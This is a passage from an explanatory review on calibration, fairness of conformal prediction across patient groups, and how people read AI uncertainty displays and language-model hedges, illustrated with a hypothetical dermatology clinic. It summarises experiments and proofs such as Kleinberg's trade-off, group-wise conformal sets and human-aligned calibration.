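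Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibration barely reduces overall accuracy. They note that it does not address unfair data. If the labels undercount cancers in a group, the corrected predictions will underestimate that group's risk.

Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, argue that companies have seldom used multicalibration because they had to define every group by hand, the methods ran slowly on large datasets, and overfitting could make predictions worse. With their method, MCGrad, a developer lists only features, such as age and country. MCGrad fits decision trees that take these features and the model's prediction as inputs to find regions where the prediction is wrong. It corrects the predictions, then repeats the process until the loss on held-out data begins to rise. If the first round increases that loss, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged.

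Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In live comparisons it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models, and it reduced expected calibration error for 86% of a separate set of more than 120 models. These results are good, but Meta has far more data than a clinic does. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) later proved in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that the corrections shrink as the rounds continue. Their experiments confirm that the method still needs held-out data to determine when to stop.

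### Calibration and equal error rates

Even a model calibrated within every group can look unfair by another standard. The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants received higher risk scores on average than white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that the scores were calibrated for both groups.

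Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that both sides could be right. They considered three conditions, which at the clinic would be:

1. Stated risks are calibrated within each group.
2. Patients without cancer have the same average stated risk in each group.
3. Patients with cancer have the same average stated risk in each group.

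All three can hold only if the groups have the same cancer rate or the model predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Let *b* be a group's cancer rate, *x* the average stated risk of its patients without cancer, and *y* that of its patients with cancer. Calibration makes the group's average stated risk equal to *b*, so

(1 − b) × x + b × y = b, or x = (1 − y) × b / (1 − b).

For the over-seventies, *b* is 8% and *x* = 0.087 × (1 − y). For younger patients, *b* is 3% and *x* = 0.031 × (1 − y). Both *x* and *y* can be the same in the two groups only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise, at least one of them must differ. For example, if patients with cancer have an average stated risk of 30% in both groups, healthy older patients average 6.1% and healthy younger ones 2.2%. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conflict remains when the conditions only have to hold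 approximately.

Could a designer settle for calibration and just one of the other conditions? Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show that this is sometimes possible, but at an unattractive price. Suppose that calibrated models give cancers an average risk of 40% among older patients and 30% among younger ones. If nobody can improve the model for younger patients, equality means making it worse for older ones. The method replaces some older patients' estimates, chosen at random, with the group's overall 8%. The share to replace is

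(0.40 − 0.30) / (0.40 − 0.08) = 31%.

The estimates stay calibrated, but nearly a third of older patients no longer get an individual estimate. The difference between healthy patients in the two groups also widens, from 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error rates. When they applied the method to COMPAS scores, they found no solution, because even giving every white defendant the same score would not have made the errors equal.

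Unequal error rates are not always a sign of discrimination. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine forecasts of an 80% chance of rain each day in one city and 20% in another, followed by rain on eight days out of ten in the first and two out of ten in the second. Both forecasts matched how often it rained, yet the sunny days had a forecast of 80% in the first city and only 20% in the second. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept, however, that equalising error rates may be justified as a deliberate correction for past discrimination.

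Pleiss and colleagues advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates instead of pursuing a weakened version of both. For the clinic, calibration within groups seems the better choice, because the doctor compares the stated risk with a threshold that reflects how harmful each kind of error is. If a stated risk of 4% meant an actual risk of 8% for some patients, the doctor would have to know which ones and adjust. The clinic should still publish missed cancers and needless referrals for each group. If one group does worse, more training cases or better photographs can reduce both kinds of error without withholding information from anyone.

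### An experiment on equal coverage

Group-wise conformal prediction gives every group the same coverage, but it doesn't necessarily help people equally with every group. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 600 paid online participants, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024; published at ICLR 2025).

Each of the three tasks had 200 participants. In the first, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. In the second, they read a short biography and chose from 10 occupations. In the third, they listened to an actor's voice and chose from eight emotions. The people in the photographs were grouped by apparent age, and the biography subjects and actors were grouped by gender.

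Each participant worked under one of four conditions: no help, ordinary conformal sets, group-wise conformal sets, or "average-k" sets, which use one probability cut-off chosen to produce a given average set size. The target coverage was 90% for all the sets. After 20 practice questions, every participant answered 50 more, for 30,000 answers in total.

Cresswell and colleagues measured the benefit by how much the sets multiplied the odds of a right answer, compared with no help. The group-wise sets multiplied the odds by 1.37 for photographs of younger people and by 0.91 for photographs of older people. The ratio of these two figures is 1.37/0.91 = 1.51, whereas equal benefit would give 1.

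| Task | Sets | Largest coverage gap (percentage points) | Largest gap in average set size | Largest ratio between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Ordinary | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Group-wise | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Ordinary | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Group-wise | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices | Ordinary | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
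| | Group-wise | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, group-wise sets came closest to equal coverage but had a larger ratio than ordinary sets. Cresswell and colleagues propose that set size explains this. When a model is less accurate for one group, ordinary sets usually miss the true label more often for that group. With the same model and score, group-wise sets can raise that group's coverage only by adding labels to its sets, while the easier group's sets become shorter. Short lists help people more than long ones, and a single answer helps most. Equal coverage therefore gives the most useful sets to the group the model already handled best.

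### Equal set sizes as an alternative

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising average set sizes, or the share of sets with a single label, instead of coverage. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against equal coverage, because they compared set sizes across the conditions afterwards and didn't test sets designed to have equal sizes. The average-k sets for biographies are also an exception, as their sizes were almost identical for women and men but the ratio was still 1.34.

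The proposal can also make coverage less equal. For photographs, the ordinary sets differed less in size between groups than the group-wise sets did, but their coverage differed by 11.4 percentage points between age groups. At the clinic, such a gap could mean that the sets omit melanoma more often for one group. Sizes can also be equalized unhelpfully, by adding labels to the easier group's sets until they are as long as everyone else's.

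The experiment may not predict what doctors would do. More than half of the participants were in their twenties, and none needed expertise to take part. They earned a bonus of one penny for each right answer, learned the correct answer after every question, and saw no probabilities beside the labels. The score counted all mistakes equally, though a missed cancer is far worse than a needless referral. Some groups were also small. The test set had only 91 photographs of older people, and the apparent harm to that group (0.91) was not statistically significant. The largest of several ratios also tends to exceed 1 by chance, although chance is a less convincing explanation for the same ordering appearing in three tasks.

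The main follow-up, *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding but isn't an independent replication, because its team includes two of the original researchers. The study replaced the human participants with language models. Group-wise sets again produced more unequal benefits than ordinary sets in all three tasks, but the effect sizes differed greatly from those with human participants.

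| Task | People, ordinary sets | People, group-wise sets | Language models, ordinary sets | Language models, group-wise sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 51% | 9% | 38% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Voices | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

*How much more the best-served group benefited than the worst-served one. A ratio of 1.26 appears as 26%.*

Liu and colleagues present language models as a cheap first check, not a substitute for people. No one seems to have replicated their results with new human participants yet.

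They also added a fourth task, predicting income, and compared five ways of building sets. In every task, benefits tended to be more equal with methods that had smaller differences in set size, and less equal with methods that had smaller differences in coverage. Their preferred compromise, label-clustered conformal prediction, sets separate thresholds for clusters of labels with similar scores instead of for groups of people. At the clinic, diagnoses that are hard to recognise might share one threshold and easy ones another, whatever the patient's age. This method gave relatively equal benefits and a useful gain in accuracy, though its sets for photographs were longer than ordinary ones (2.92 labels compared with 2.62).

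The choice between equal coverage and equal set size depends partly on who uses the sets. If software refers every patient whose set includes melanoma, the sets' coverage of melanoma within each group determines what share of that group's melanomas the software misses, and larger sets mainly lead to extra referrals. If a doctor picks a diagnosis from the set, the clinic should compare the doctor's accuracy with and without the sets for each group, because neither coverage nor set size directly measures how much the sets help the doctor.

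## Showing uncertainty to the person who decides

The doctor at the hypothetical clinic sees only what is on the screen, and can misread an uncertainty estimate even when it is perfectly calibrated for every group of patients. The common ways of displaying uncertainty suit different uses and tend to cause different mistakes.

| Display | Example | What the doctor can do with it | Likely misreading |
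|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Risk of cancer: 8%" | Compare it with the 5% referral threshold | Taking a small number to mean no risk |
| Prediction set | "Mole or melanoma" | Check each alternative in turn | Treating the two as equally likely, or a single diagnosis as certain |
| Range | "Thickness: 0.3 to 0.6 mm" | Plan for both ends | Treating a range that contains one's own guess as proof of the guess |
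| Chart | Dots showing each ensemble member's estimate | See whether the estimates agree | Mistaking disagreement about the risk for the risk itself |
| Phrase | "Probably benign" | Take it in at a glance | Attaching the wrong probability to the words |

*Invented examples.*

Most of the experiments below used paid online participants, not professionals.

### A picture of the uncertainty beside the prediction

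In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), 445 people used census, credit and school records to judge which of two outcomes was correct, such as whether or not a student would pass a class. About a third worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Everyone judged 40 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

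Seeing the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations. Adding the uncertainty raised it by roughly another 0.27, which only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their own answers also followed their accuracy more closely. Even so, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw the prediction alone. Both groups had the same facts about each case as the AI, so they had little to add.

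The experiment doesn't show how good the uncertainty estimates have to be. To estimate uncertainty, Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and took the range of the AI's probabilities for them. They checked the estimates by computing a Brier score for each case, and found low scores where the AI was right. But almost any estimate would score low in those cases, because the score is below 0.25 whenever the probabilities fall on the correct side of 50%. The check therefore doesn't show that the displayed probabilities were calibrated.

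A second experiment, with 600 people, compared four pictures of the uncertainty. Each showed either a single point or a distribution, drawn either with a needle or as a dotplot, which shows the distribution's shape. Marusich and colleagues expected distributions and dotplots to do better but found no significant differences. This is less surprising for a yes-or-no decision, which usually depends only on the average probability.

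### The trial of prediction sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) reported a preregistered trial with 450 people, which preceded the experiment on equal coverage described in the previous section. Each person did one of three tasks with either no help, a list of the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. There were 50 people in each combination of task and condition. Within each task, the three-answer lists and the conformal sets had about the same coverage, and people knew what it was.

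| Task | Possible answers | Accuracy of the model alone | Average conformal set | Gain over no help | Gain over three-answer lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 20 | 83% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in online comments | 10 | 67% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of name in sentences | 10 | 91% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

*Gains in people's accuracy from conformal sets, in standard deviations.*

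Conformal sets significantly outperformed fixed lists in all three tasks, but they didn't consistently save time. People were clearly faster with them only when classifying names. In the other tasks, the effort of reading a list may have offset the benefit of a shortlist.

We can't tell from the trial why conformal sets worked better than fixed lists, because they differed in two ways. Conformal sets were shorter on average, and their length indicated how uncertain the model was. In a follow-up on the emotions task, a less efficient procedure produced sets averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5. Accuracy was 57%, compared with 59% for the shorter sets and 55% for fixed lists, but these gaps are small for groups of 50. People did about equally well under both procedures when the sets were the same size, but the less efficient procedure produced fewer sets with a single answer, where people did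 best. Much of the benefit may therefore come from single-answer sets, which amount to ordinary predictions.

The model alone was more accurate than the people it assisted on the emotion and name tasks. On the photograph task, unaided people beat the model even though they saw each photograph for only 0.22 seconds. Conformal sets raised their accuracy further, so this task achieved complementarity overall, though not for every kind of object. Where the model was poor, as with bandages and batteries, the sets tended to make people less accurate than they were unaided.

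People chose an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, where the stated coverage was 94%, 92% and 98%. These similar rates don't show that people knew when to reject the set. Suppose the clinic's sets omit the true diagnosis for 100 of 1,000 lesions, and a doctor goes outside the set for 100 lesions picked at random. The set will be wrong for only about 10 of those, and for the other 90 the doctor will have rejected a set that contained the true diagnosis.

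### Ranges and reasons for uncertainty

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, asked 80 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses. After each estimate, people saw an AI's price range and could revise their answer. The measure of reliance was how far they moved towards the middle of the range:

reliance = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (middle of range − first estimate).

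Someone who starts at $200,000, sees a range centred on $300,000 and moves to $250,000 scores 0.5 for moving halfway. Half the participants learned that the uncertainty was aleatoric ("data uncertainty"), and the other half learned that it was epistemic ("knowledge uncertainty").

People relied less on wider ranges, which was sensible because the experimenters had put the middle of a wide range further from the true price. But reliance also depended heavily on whether a person's first estimate was inside the range. For a range of plus or minus 50% in the aleatoric group, the fitted results imply a reliance of about 0.71 when the first estimate was outside the range and 0.32 when it was inside. People apparently took the range as confirmation of their guess, although a range that wide would contain most reasonable guesses. Holstein and colleagues measured reliance, not accuracy, so we don't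 know how this affected the accuracy of people's estimates.

Showing people the reason for the uncertainty did not significantly change how much they relied on the advice. In a second experiment, another 80 people saw either one overall range or the same range with separate ratings of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was 0.48 without the ratings and 0.45 with them. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that people rejected highly uncertain advice more often when they saw the ratings.

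Everyone had passed a test on what the terms meant, so confusion about them probably doesn't explain the result. Since current methods also struggle to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, the clinic has little reason to show both on the doctor's screen. Advice such as "retake the photograph" or "consider a biopsy" would be more useful, if the developer can tell which applies.

### How people read a language model's answer

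Language models usually present an answer with an explanation but no numerical confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested what people infer from such answers. They showed 301 people answers from three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style, and people generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers. People were also only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The explanations evidently left out much of the useful information in those probabilities.

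The second experiment varied the length of the explanations and whether they began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer, but long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is A".

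Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This only simulated a system whose wording reliably matches its confidence, because no participant used one. People using such a system might learn that the wording was informative and give it more weight.

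Matching the wording still did not improve people's own answers. When people overrode the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise doubtful answers but didn't know enough to give better ones.

### Does hedging help?

Findings on hedging are mixed. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that language models seldom hedged, even when wrong. When the models were prompted to express confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. People relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty.

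Kim and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2024 with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...". According to Holstein and colleagues, that study found less reliance on the AI and better performance. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) adds that people's reactions depended heavily on the phrasing. By contrast, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

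These results can all be true, because a hedge is useful only if it appears mostly on wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges on 30, and a doctor ignores every hedged answer. If the hedges fall at random, the doctor discards 24 right answers to avoid 6 wrong ones. If 15 of the hedges fall on wrong answers, the doctor discards 15 right answers and avoids 15 wrong ones. Reliance falls by the same amount in both cases. In the second case, the doctor gains overall only if there is something better to use instead.

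### What "very likely" means

Even a well-placed hedge can convey the wrong probability. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected published human ratings of 115 phrases, averaging 336 per phrase. They then calculated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions were right.

| Phrase | Probability according to people | Best-fitting probability for GPT-4o |
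|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

On these questions, "I think" was a better sign than "very likely", the reverse of how people would read them. The last column shows the model's record on one dataset, not a fixed meaning for each phrase. The zero for "likely" probably reflects a small number of answers more than a general rule. Liu and Cohan found that the same phrase can go with different levels of internal confidence in different tasks, which is another reason not to reuse the column elsewhere.

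Read literally, the human column puts the risk of cancer at 15% for "very likely benign" and 8% for "almost certainly benign", both above the clinic's 5% referral threshold. Everyday phrases are too coarse to separate a patient at 3% from one at 8%, and *When Should I Trust This?* notes that people also differ widely in how they interpret them.

Language also matters. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese on trivia questions, half of them in English. Participants saw only the beginning of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

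People relied on confidently worded replies 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% of the time in English. They were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese, which weakens the protection offered by GPT-4o's much more frequent hedging in that language. The estimated chance of relying on a confident wrong answer is 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English, calculated by multiplying each reliance rate by the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong. The reliance and error rates come from different questions, so these estimates are better for comparing languages than for predicting errors. Developers who translate an interface should test its hedges again in the new language.

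### Numbers, explanations and evidence

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared probabilities with explanations on visual puzzles, in which people find the missing panel of a pattern, and on logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose the items so that the AI was right on exactly 60% of them, and put 20 people in each condition.

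On the visual puzzles, people working alone got 25% right. Any form of AI help raised this to 54–61%. Accuracy was highest with probabilities, but no form of help was significantly better than another. On the logic questions, explanations written by a language model were clearly best.

| Help with the logic questions | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
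|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

Only the last group did better than the AI's 60%. A likely reason is that readers can find an error by checking a written argument step by step, while a probability only indicates that there may be one. On the visual puzzles, however, people given the language model's explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for people given probabilities. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it suggests that fluent text can make an error harder to notice when readers can't easily check the text against the picture.

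Showing uncertainty in finer detail is not always safer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared markings on individual words or word fragments, on relations between parts of an answer, and on the whole answer. Marking words made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. Marking relations made them click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they thought the AI had already checked the answer. Holstein and colleagues cite a more successful design for programmers, which highlighted the code most likely to contain errors. This made them more efficient, while highlighting code the model had been unsure about generating did not.

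People use evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) varied an AI fact-checker's certainty, correctness and explanations, and let people open the underlying sources. They consistently used the sources to check the AI, though less often when the AI gave a written explanation.

### Why the results conflict

Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. An experiment with 20 people per condition has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Marusich and colleagues found a benefit of about 0.27 standard deviations, which would take roughly 215 people per condition to detect as reliably. Cohen and colleagues' result for probabilities on visual puzzles is therefore compatible with a benefit of that size.

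A larger part comes from what people can do once they know an answer is doubtful. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, confidence scores improved people's trust in the AI but not their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* attributes the lack of improvement in decisions to people struggling with the same cases as the AI. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study had the same difficulty. People who could see the photographs or follow a logical argument had an independent way to check the AI's answer. A family doctor who can examine the lesion is better placed than most of these participants, but none of these experiments tested that.

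Whether people answer before seeing the AI's answer may also matter. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people answered visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw it, even though they had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time. This gain was smaller than in the experiment where people saw the AI's answer at once, but the puzzles and participants differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Within this experiment, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. Answering first may protect people from following bad advice, but it can also make them keep a wrong answer.

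The effects of incentives and feedback are harder to assess because these experiments didn't vary them. Cresswell and colleagues paid participants for accuracy and Marusich and colleagues paid a flat fee, yet both found a benefit. Both showed participants the correct answer after every case. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that feedback about an AI's performance can influence people more than its stated confidence, even when that confidence is accurate. A doctor who waits weeks for a biopsy result has much less chance to learn when to trust the display.

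### Choices for the clinic's screen

For the referral decision, the screen should show the risk of cancer and the referral threshold together, for example "8 in 100 lesions like this are cancer; refer above 5 in 100". This avoids falsely reassuring the doctor with "benign, 92%", and the doctor doesn't have to interpret an adjective. A simple display is a reasonable default, since more elaborate charts haven't helped with decisions of this kind.

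A prediction set is more useful when the doctor has to consider many diagnoses. Each diagnosis in the set should appear with its own probability, and a set with only one diagnosis should come with the observed error rate for such sets, because the overall 90% coverage rate doesn't apply to them. If the screen shows a range, it should also mark the most likely value, to give the doctor something more precise to compare with a first guess.

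If the clinic uses a language model, its developer should match each phrase that expresses uncertainty to a calibrated number and show that number beside it. Explanations should be about equally long whether the model is sure or not, since people mistake length for reliability. Uncertain answers should come with something the doctor can check, such as the guideline behind a recommendation or similar photographs with confirmed diagnoses. Some researchers also alter the displayed confidence to suit the person reading it, as the next section describes.

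The clinic should then test the screen on past cases with known diagnoses, with and without the uncertainty display. It should count missed cancers and needless referrals for each group of patients, because doctors can like a display that doesn't help them. In Cohen and colleagues' logic experiment, people trusted the AI slightly more with probabilities than with an expert's explanation (4.0 and 3.8 out of 5), but they got fewer questions right. A single clinic won't have hundreds of doctors to compare, so each doctor should judge many cases with the display and many different cases without it.

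## Fitting the AI's confidence to the person's own judgement

A calibrated probability matches how often the model is right, but a doctor still has to combine it with their own judgement. Some researchers therefore doubt that it is always the best number to show. They have tried exaggerating it, understating it, and recalculating it from the doctor's first impression.

### Evidence that miscalibration does harm

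In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people which of three American cities a photograph showed. People answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs for every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

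| AI's average confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy | Gain in accuracy with a warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

*The last column comes from a second experiment with another 126 people.*

An error of ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit. The overconfident AI led people to follow more wrong advice, and the underconfident AI led them to reject more correct advice. Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the problem. Participants had no feedback, so they could judge the AI only by how often it agreed with them.

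In the second experiment, people read beforehand whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and they learned the right answers to ten practice photographs. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem, but their accuracy hardly improved. With the overconfident AI, they followed wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often. Distrusting its confidence seems to have made them distrust its answers too, although these were as accurate as before.

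### Evidence that exaggeration can help

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, got the opposite result. Their participants chose between two answers about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, the presence of sarcasm in a comment, or a person's income. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. Participants adjusted their answers only about half the time they received advice.

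Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict these reactions, then used it to find the distortion that would most improve people's final answers. The distortion has the same form as Platt scaling. It converts the confidence in the recommended answer back into a score gap, multiplies the gap by α and adds β.

With α = 1 and β = 1, chosen here for illustration, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 96%, and the displayed confidence never falls below 73%. The recommended answer stays the same.

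They then tested the fitted distortion on 50 new people per task, who saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks in Britain, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

The quality of the advice may explain much of the conflict between the two studies. The advice about paintings was right 90% of the time, while unaided people were right 64% of the time, so most of them would have gained by following it more. In the study by Li and colleagues, the AI was right 70% of the time, barely more than the 65% that people achieved alone, so persuading people to follow it more mostly led them to adopt its mistakes. The instructions may also have mattered. When Vodrahalli and colleagues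 first collected data, they told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate. If the later participants read the same figure, the AI's exaggerated confidence partly corrected for this understatement of its accuracy.

Exaggerating the AI's confidence to help people choose the likelier answer can be dangerous when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. At the hypothetical clinic, the distortion would raise a 92% confidence in "benign" to 97%, lowering the displayed risk of cancer from 8% to 3%. The doctor would then send home a patient who should be referred. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that a developer could fit the distortion with a loss function that accounts for more serious mistakes, but they didn't test this.

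### Why a calibrated number can be hard to use

People may misuse a calibrated probability even if they understand it perfectly. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) attribute this to information the person has but the model lacks.

Suppose the clinic has a second model, which estimates the probability that a rash is fungal. The doctor prescribes an antifungal cream if the rash is more likely than not to be fungal. Before seeing the model's estimate, the doctor is doubtful that the rash is fungal half the time and sure that it is the other half. The rash is fungal in 60% of the patients for whom the model outputs 60%, but the rate is 40% when the doctor is doubtful and 80% when the doctor is sure.

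The 60% is calibrated but wrong for both groups. A doctor who took it at face value would treat everyone, while a doctor who gave enough weight to their own doubts would treat only the second group, which is the best choice. The problem is harder when the true rate falls as one of the confidences rises. We can show this by adding the patients for whom the model outputs 50%.

| | Model outputs 50% | Model outputs 60% |
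|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 55% | 40% |
| Doctor sure | 45% | 80% |

*Invented rates of fungal infection, with 100 patients in each of the four groups.*

The model is still perfectly calibrated. The doctor's confidence is informative too, because infection is more common overall when the doctor is sure (62.5%) than when the doctor is doubtful (47.5%). The best policy is to treat the two groups with infection rates above 50%, which makes 250 of the 400 decisions correct. But under this policy, a doubtful doctor has to treat patients when the model outputs 50% and withhold treatment when it outputs 60%.

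Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that no rational person would behave this way. A doctor who treats a patient at given levels of their own and the model's confidence should also treat if either were higher. The best rule that meets this condition is to treat only when the doctor is sure and the model outputs 60%, which gets 240 decisions right. They prove that such losses can occur even when the model outputs the exact probability given its inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a related result that no nontrivial fixed rule for combining calibrated confidences from several predictors can guarantee doing at least as well as the worst predictor.

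The proposed remedy is human alignment, which requires that the true rate never falls when either the model's or the person's confidence rises and the other doesn't fall. The largest violation in the table is the drop from 55% to 40%. If a right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, a rational person's average loss is at most 2.5 times the largest violation. Here that limit is 0.375 points per patient, but the actual loss is 0.025, so a large violation doesn't necessarily mean a large loss.

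The clinic can achieve alignment by recording the doctor's confidence first and then correcting the model's output separately for doubtful and sure doctors. This is a simple form of multicalibration. For a doubtful doctor, 50% becomes 55% and 60% becomes 40%. For a sure doctor, 50% becomes 45% and 60% becomes 80%. A doctor who follows the new numbers gets all 250 decisions right. Unlike the exaggerated confidences, the new numbers still match observed frequencies, and they contain more information than the original outputs.

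### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first examined answers from 471 people on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People with advice outperformed the advice alone only on the city photographs, where alignment was nearly perfect. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this was weak evidence that alignment was the cause.

They then ran an experiment with 703 people, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each of 24 rounds, a computer drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, stated how likely the drawn card was to be red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess.

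The AI was calibrated by design. For each probability it displayed, one pile's share of red cards was above that figure and another's was below it by the same amount. The experimenters varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group, the visible cards tended to include too few red cards when the pile's share of red was above the AI's figure, and too many when it was below. People therefore tended to be less confident in red when red was more likely.

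| Group | Largest violation of alignment |
|---|---|
| Visible cards drawn fairly | 0.06 |
| Visible cards biased away from the AI's figure | 0.10 |
| Visible cards biased towards the AI's figure | 0.20 |
| The same bias towards the AI's figure, with the AI's probabilities corrected | 0.12 |

When people's first guess was not the likelier colour, the two better-aligned groups chose the likelier colour as their final guess more often than the poorly aligned group did, by at least 15 percentage points. The correction, fitted with data from 302 of the participants, improved final guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for this improvement was strong when the first guess was already the likelier colour, but weak when it wasn't.

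The 2-point difference is the better guide to what a developer could gain, because only the AI's numbers differed between those two groups. The 15-point difference comes from groups that saw different cards. In the poorly aligned group, the misleading cards moved people's guesses closer to the AI's figure, so the AI had fewer chances to contradict a bad guess. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from a finer correction or more calibration data.

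### Learning when to trust the AI

The theory limits the best score a rational person could get. In the card game, this limit barely differed between groups, but people's actual scores differed more. Alignment might therefore help mainly by making a good strategy easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies this possibility.

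Regret is the total expected payoff that a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Suppose the learner uses H levels of confidence and the AI uses B. In the worst case, regret after T decisions grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps it to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many levels the AI uses, because the learner needs only one cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of their own. A learner with four levels, using an AI with ten, would have to learn four cut-offs instead of 40 separate answers.

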